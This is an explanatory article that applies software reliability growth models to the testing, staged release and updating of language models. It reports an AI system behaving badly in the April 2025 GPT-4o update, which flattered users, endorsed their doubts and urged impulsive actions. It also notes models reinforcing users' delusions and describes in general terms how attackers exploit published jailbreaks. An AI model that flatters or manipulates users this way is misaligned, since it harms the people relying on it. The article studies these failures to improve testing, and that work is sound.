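| 0 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.00005% | 0.0090% | 0.0001% | 0.0092% |
| 100,000 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.00009% | 0.00009% |

The failure rate falls by a factor of about 110 over the first 1,000 queries, and it takes another 99,000 queries to fall by roughly that factor again. After the first 1,000 queries, the developer has probably repaired only one of the three faults, but that fault caused 99% of the failures.

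### A limit that needs only the number of faults

Developers don't know the rates in advance. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (1996), derived a limit that does without them. A single fault contributes r · exp(−rt) to the expected failure rate. The derivative of this with respect to r is

(1 − rt) · exp(−rt)

which is zero at r = 1/t. The largest possible contribution is therefore 1/(et), where e is 2.718, and for N faults

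f(t) ≤ N/(et)

After t test queries, testers have probably found and fixed any fault that affects many more than one in t queries, and much rarer faults add little to the failure rate users see. The faults that add most are those testers would expect to meet about once. With 100 faults and a million test queries, the failure rate after release is at most 0.0037% on average, whatever the rates of the individual faults.

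The true rate equals this limit only if every fault has a rate of exactly 1/t. In the three-fault example, the limit after 1,000 queries is 0.11%, twelve times the true rate. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that if fault rates are spread evenly over five orders of magnitude, the limit is about four times too high. In a later paper, *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, they derive a less pessimistic limit by assuming that fault rates follow a log-normal distribution.

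They also compared the original limit with failure records. In an experiment with 31 known faults and random test inputs, the program usually ran at least as long between failures as the limit implied. The worst exception came from a fault that a repair had introduced. Records from telephone exchanges were also mostly consistent with the limit, but reliability sometimes fell below the prediction, apparently when new sites used the software differently.

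N, the number of faults, is hard to estimate for a language model. Engineers can estimate it for a program from the number of lines of code, but a model's weights have no obvious equivalent.

### Why many small faults slow progress

With three widely spaced faults, the failure rate falls in steps. With hundreds, the steps merge into a slow, steady decline. Suppose the faults are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, with k of them for every 2.718-fold range of rates. The number with rates between r and r + dr is then (k/r)dr, and

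f(t) = ∫ (k/r) · r · exp(−rt) dr = k/t

If there are 100 faults in every tenfold range, k is about 43. The failure rate is then 0.043% after 100,000 test queries and 0.0043% after a million. Each further tenfold improvement takes ten times as many queries and about 100 more repairs.

Before anyone had a theory for this pattern, a study of IBM's mainframe operating systems in the 1980s found that the chance of a failure fell roughly as k/t. Brady, Anderson and Ball, in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, explained it in work from 1995 and 1996 using mathematics from thermodynamics. They connect it with an engineers' rule of thumb that software needs at least 10,000 hours of testing to run for 10,000 hours between failures.

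### The standard growth models

Engineers have proposed dozens of formulas for predicting how reliability will grow. Sommerville (2008), in *Reliability growth models*, describes the simplest, which Jelinski and Moranda published in 1972. It assumes that all faults are equally likely to cause a failure, so each repair lowers the failure rate by the same amount. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, give a continuous version of this and an alternative in which each repair helps less than the one before:

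exponential: f(t) = f₀ · exp(−f₀t/ν)

logarithmic: f(t) = f₀/(1 + f₀θt)

Here f₀ is the failure rate at the start, ν is the number of failures that unlimited testing would produce, and θ is the proportion by which each repair lowers the rate. After long testing, the second formula approaches 1/(θt), which is the k/t law with k = 1/θ.

The choice between them matters a great deal. The table uses f₀ = 1%, ν = 100 and θ = 1% so that both curves start at the same level and begin to fall at the same speed.

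| Test queries | Exponential | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.37% | 0.50% |
| 100,000 | 0.00005% | 0.09% |

A tester could hardly tell the formulas apart using the first 10,000 queries, but their forecasts for 100,000 queries differ by a factor of 2,000. The logarithmic formula is the safer assumption for a model with many rare faults.

Both formulas predict steady improvement. Littlewood and Verrall's 1973 model is more realistic because it lets each repair have a random effect, including a harmful one. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) considers growth models of little use for predicting the future reliability of software in development, mainly because corrections sometimes add defects.

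### When the repair is retraining

The Jelinski–Moranda model assumes that developers correct faults instantly without adding new ones, and that software operates the same way in testing as in production, according to *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models* (2025). None of these assumptions fits language models well.

New versions bring new faults. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 900 public test questions, 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably better or worse only if its success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points and by more than chance would explain. When they shuffled the version labels at random, almost no questions met these criteria.

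| Upgrade | Test | Change in average score | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Hard mathematics | +7.3 points | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Hard mathematics | −4.1 points | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 points | 6.7% | 13.3% |

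The last drop shrinks to 0.04 points if the grader ignores surface formatting. A person might not notice a change in formatting, but a program that expects an exact format would break. Xu and Wu deliberately chose tests of intermediate difficulty for the models, so easier questions would show less change in both directions. The upgrades were also whole new models, and a small fix may do less damage.

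The new failures are hard to predict from the old model. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied questions that small open models answered correctly before an update and incorrectly after it. Asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 answered the blue whale, which the test counts as correct, and Qwen3 answered the howler monkey. The old model's low confidence explained only part of these failures, and it explained less as tasks got harder. A tester who rechecks only the questions that the old model answered with low confidence will miss some failures.

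When retraining introduces a fault, the testing time for that fault starts from zero. If a model's failure rate has reached 0.0043% after a million queries and retraining adds a fault that affects 1 in 10,000 queries, the failure rate more than triples. Bishop and Bloomfield show that a fault introduced at time t_c adds at most 1/(e(t − t_c)) to the failure rate, so a single bad repair matters less as testing continues. But this takes a long period without further changes, and AI companies update their models many times a year.

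Retraining may also repair the failing example and leave most of the fault, as Redwood Research suspected with its injury classifier. Suppose each repair removes only half of the queries that trigger a fault. Its rate then falls at a speed of at least r²/2 on average, so

r(t) ≤ r₀/(1 + r₀t/2)

For large t this is 2/t, so the failure rate from even a single fault now falls slowly. A fault that initially causes failures on 1 in 100 queries could still cause them on up to 0.17% of queries after 1,000 tests, compared with 0.00005% if the first repair had removed it completely. Slow diagnosis has a milder effect. If developers need to see d failures before they can repair a fault, Bishop and Bloomfield's limit becomes Nd/(et).

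Finally, test queries differ from users' queries. If fault i appears at rate gᵢ in testing and rᵢ in use, the failure rate after release is

f(t) = Σᵢ rᵢ · exp(−gᵢt)

A fault that affects 1 in 1,000 user queries but only 1 in a million test queries has a 90% chance of surviving 100,000 tests. If it does, it adds 0.1% to the failure rate users see, more than twice the 0.043% that the k/t law gave for that much testing. Brady and colleagues describe this pattern in ordinary software companies, where one team tests a program until failures become rare, and then a second tester quickly finds several important bugs. They recommend having different testers work in parallel instead of one after another.

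### The same service on different dates

The model a user queries can change even if the user doesn't switch to a new one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) recounts that Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large changes on several tasks. When they asked the same version again, its answers disagreed in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases, so disagreement between dates has to exceed those rates to suggest that the model changed.

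*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) studied 20-turn conversations in which a model plays a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. It compared its own tests of ChatGPT-5 through the API in October 2025 with another project's results from mid-August, using the same 14 opening messages and the same model name. In August, bad behavior such as reinforcing the delusion was about ten times as common as good behavior such as pushing back. In October, the ratio was roughly the reverse. OpenAI can point that model name at newer versions, so the model behind it may well have changed. Behavior also depended on how people reached the model, with ChatGPT-4o behaving badly nearly twice as much through the API as in the ChatGPT interface.

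Requesting a fixed model version helps keep behavior stable, but behavior can still change. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that a model with a fixed version name began refusing two questions about veterinary cases between June and August, and also changed how often it reasoned before answering. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test one day, but the version it wrote the next day failed a security test. This is weak evidence that the service changed, because two samples from an unchanged model can also differ.

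Successive versions of a model also don't become steadily more robust to attacks. *Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2023) tested successive versions of GPT, Llama and Qwen. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 was harder to jailbreak than the versions before and after it, but it did worst of the three at classifying altered sentences and at rejecting made-up answers. Whether that version looked like an improvement on the previous one therefore depended on which of these abilities was tested.

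### What users and attackers meet after release

Release speeds up the discovery of faults because users send far more queries than testers do. Suppose a developer releases a model after 100,000 test queries, users send a million queries a day, and the developer repairs every fault seen so far at the end of each week. With 100 faults per tenfold range and perfect repairs, the k/t law gives these figures:

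| | Failure rate | Failures that week | Chance that a reviewer's 1,000 queries include a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 0.043% | about 3,000 | 35% |
| Week 2 | 0.0006% | about 43 | 0.6% |
| Week 10 | 0.00007% | about 5 | 0.07% |

Two honest reviewers would describe quite different products if one tested the model in the first week after release and the other in the second. Actual repairs are slower and less complete than this example assumes, so the difference should be smaller in practice. A new version can also reverse it, so that the later reviewer sees more failures.

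The number of known failures also rises while the failure rate falls. In this example, users run into about 185 different faults in the first week and 30 new ones in the second. Anyone who follows the product through published failures sees a growing list, even though the company's measurements may correctly show that the model keeps improving.

The kind of complaint changes as well. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) found that, across successive versions of open models, user reports shifted from models that would not run to models that ran but gave poor answers. In one comparison, the share of reported failures caused by software defects rose from 4.7% to 26.5% as easier configuration problems disappeared. These are shares of reports, so they don't show that such defects became more common.

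Attackers gain from time in a way that ordinary users do not, because they need only one fault and can share it. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, Anderson gives an extreme example of a system with a million faults, each of which would take a billion hours to find on average. An attacker who can use any of them needs about 1,000 hours to find one. A defender who searches for a million hours finds about 1,000 faults, but has a 99.9% chance of missing the one the attacker found. Fixing those 1,000 faults lowers the overall failure rate by only 0.1%.

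Once someone publishes an attack, a query that was almost never sent can quickly become common. The failure rate on attackers' queries therefore tends to jump when an attack becomes known and drop when the developer blocks it. Someone who tries the attack before the patch will report that the model fails nearly every time, while someone who tries it a day after the patch may be unable to reproduce the failure.

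### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A fault that is not rare can still get through several kinds of testing, as happened when OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

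OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, the model's sycophancy was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce it, and on Monday began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to the company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a great many people could have encountered the problem in those few days.

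OpenAI first blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, then gave more detail in a second account. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. It also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Tests of individual changes can't find a new fault like this, because it comes from the combination.

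The new version had passed OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, which it has since called "the wrong call".

Longer testing with the same measurements would probably not have helped. In the formula for mismatched tests, gᵢ, the rate at which testers notice a fault, is close to zero when no grader looks for that kind of failure. The trial with real users had the same weakness, because people often rate agreeable answers highly, so the fault raised the ratings that should have revealed it.

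OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy, giving more weight to testers' doubts, promising to treat behavior problems as reasons to block a release, and planning an optional "alpha" phase in which volunteers try some models early. Giving more weight to testers' doubts may be the most useful of these changes, since a test for sycophancy can't detect the next unexpected fault. OpenAI also limited the harm to days by quickly rolling back the update, which it could do only because the previous version was still available.

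### When to stop testing

Musa and Ackerman's rule is to set a target failure rate before testing begins, draw test inputs in the proportions that users will send them, and keep testing until the growth model shows, at a chosen level of confidence, that the software has met the target. In their example, after 98 failures the model predicted that reaching the target would take about five more hours of computing time and five more repairs, with 95% upper limits of about 10 hours and 14 repairs. The rule gives managers a date to plan for, but that date depends on the choice of growth formula, which can change a forecast 2,000-fold, as the earlier comparison showed.

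Counting the faults that testers have seen exactly once avoids that choice. The expected number of these after t queries is Σᵢ rᵢt · exp(−rᵢt), which is t times the failure rate that remains once developers have repaired every fault seen. Hence

remaining failure rate ≈ (faults seen exactly once)/t

If 100,000 queries reveal 40 faults that each caused a single failure, the remaining failure rate is about 0.04%. This is Turing's idea about facts missing from a training text, applied to faults. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought it into software testing from ecology, where researchers use it to estimate the chance that the next animal they catch belongs to a new species. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes how to extrapolate the estimate to predict what further testing would gain.

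The estimate doesn't require N or any of the individual rates. But testers have to record repeated failures before making repairs, and someone must decide which failures share a fault. The estimate also applies only to the distribution the queries came from, and it assumes that the repairs work.

A third rule compares costs. Anderson suggests that a company should move from paid testers to outside users about when finding and removing faults starts to cost more than the damage they could do in a trial release. If users' queries reveal faults as well as test queries do, and repairs continue after release, one more test query is worth its cost c only if it is less than the expected harm from one user's query. With harm C per failure, testing should stop when

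C · f(t) = c

Under the k/t law this gives t = kC/c. Suppose k is 43 and a test query costs one cent. If a failure does $1 of harm, testing should stop after about 4,300 queries, when 1% of answers still fail. If it does $100 of harm, about 430,000 queries are worthwhile. For a failure that does $1 billion of harm, the formula gives over four trillion queries, so testing alone can't make the release safe enough. The developer then needs other protection, such as separate checks on the answers or restrictions on who can use the model.

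The calculation changes when repairs after release are impossible, as they largely are once people have downloaded a model's weights. The total cost of testing and failures over M uses is then ct + CMk/t, and it is lowest at

t = √(kCM/c)

If each failure does $100 of harm and the model is used a billion times, this comes to about 21 million test queries, nearly 50 times as many as for a model that the company can keep repairing.

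### Releasing early, testing longer and releasing in stages

| Choice | What it gains | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Early release | Users find faults quickly, in the proportions that matter | Many users meet failures before the repairs |
| Longer testing | Fewer failures in the first weeks | Testers' time, delay, and little progress on faults the tests don't trigger |
| Staged release | Real queries with fewer people exposed | Slow discovery of rare faults; the first users may be unusual |

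A staged release gives the new version to a small share of users first. If a service receives a million queries a day, a 1% stage handles 10,000 of them. A fault that affects one query in 1,000 then causes about 10 failures a day instead of 1,000, which is still enough for the developer to notice it and stop the release. A fault that affects one query in a million appears only once every 100 days on average, so the developer will probably not see it until after the full release. Staging is therefore most useful against common faults that the company's own tests missed. The GPT-4o update had such a fault, but its small trial still failed to protect users, because a stage works only if someone measures the right behavior and is prepared to stop the release.

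Release rules often set a testing window in days, such as 30 or 90, but the length of the window matters less than the number of test queries run in it. At 100,000 test queries a day, a 30-day window provides three million queries and a 90-day window provides nine million. Under the k/t law with k = 43, the longer window cuts the failure rate at release from about 0.0014% to 0.0005%. A team that ran 300,000 queries a day would reach the same rate in 30 days.

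During the extra 60 days of testing, people also keep using the old model. If it fails on 0.01% of a million queries a day, users see about 100 failures a day, compared with 14 or fewer from the new model. The delay therefore exposes them to more than 5,000 additional failures. The longer testing prevents only about k · ln 3 ≈ 48 failures over the long run after release, if the developer repairs each fault as soon as a user sees it.

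This comparison favors the shorter window when failures are minor, similar in kind and easy to repair. It can favor the longer one when the new model could do harm that the old one could not, since one such failure might outweigh thousands of ordinary ones. The extra time is then best used to have experts search for that harm, make repairs and run new tests, because another six million routine queries may never trigger it.
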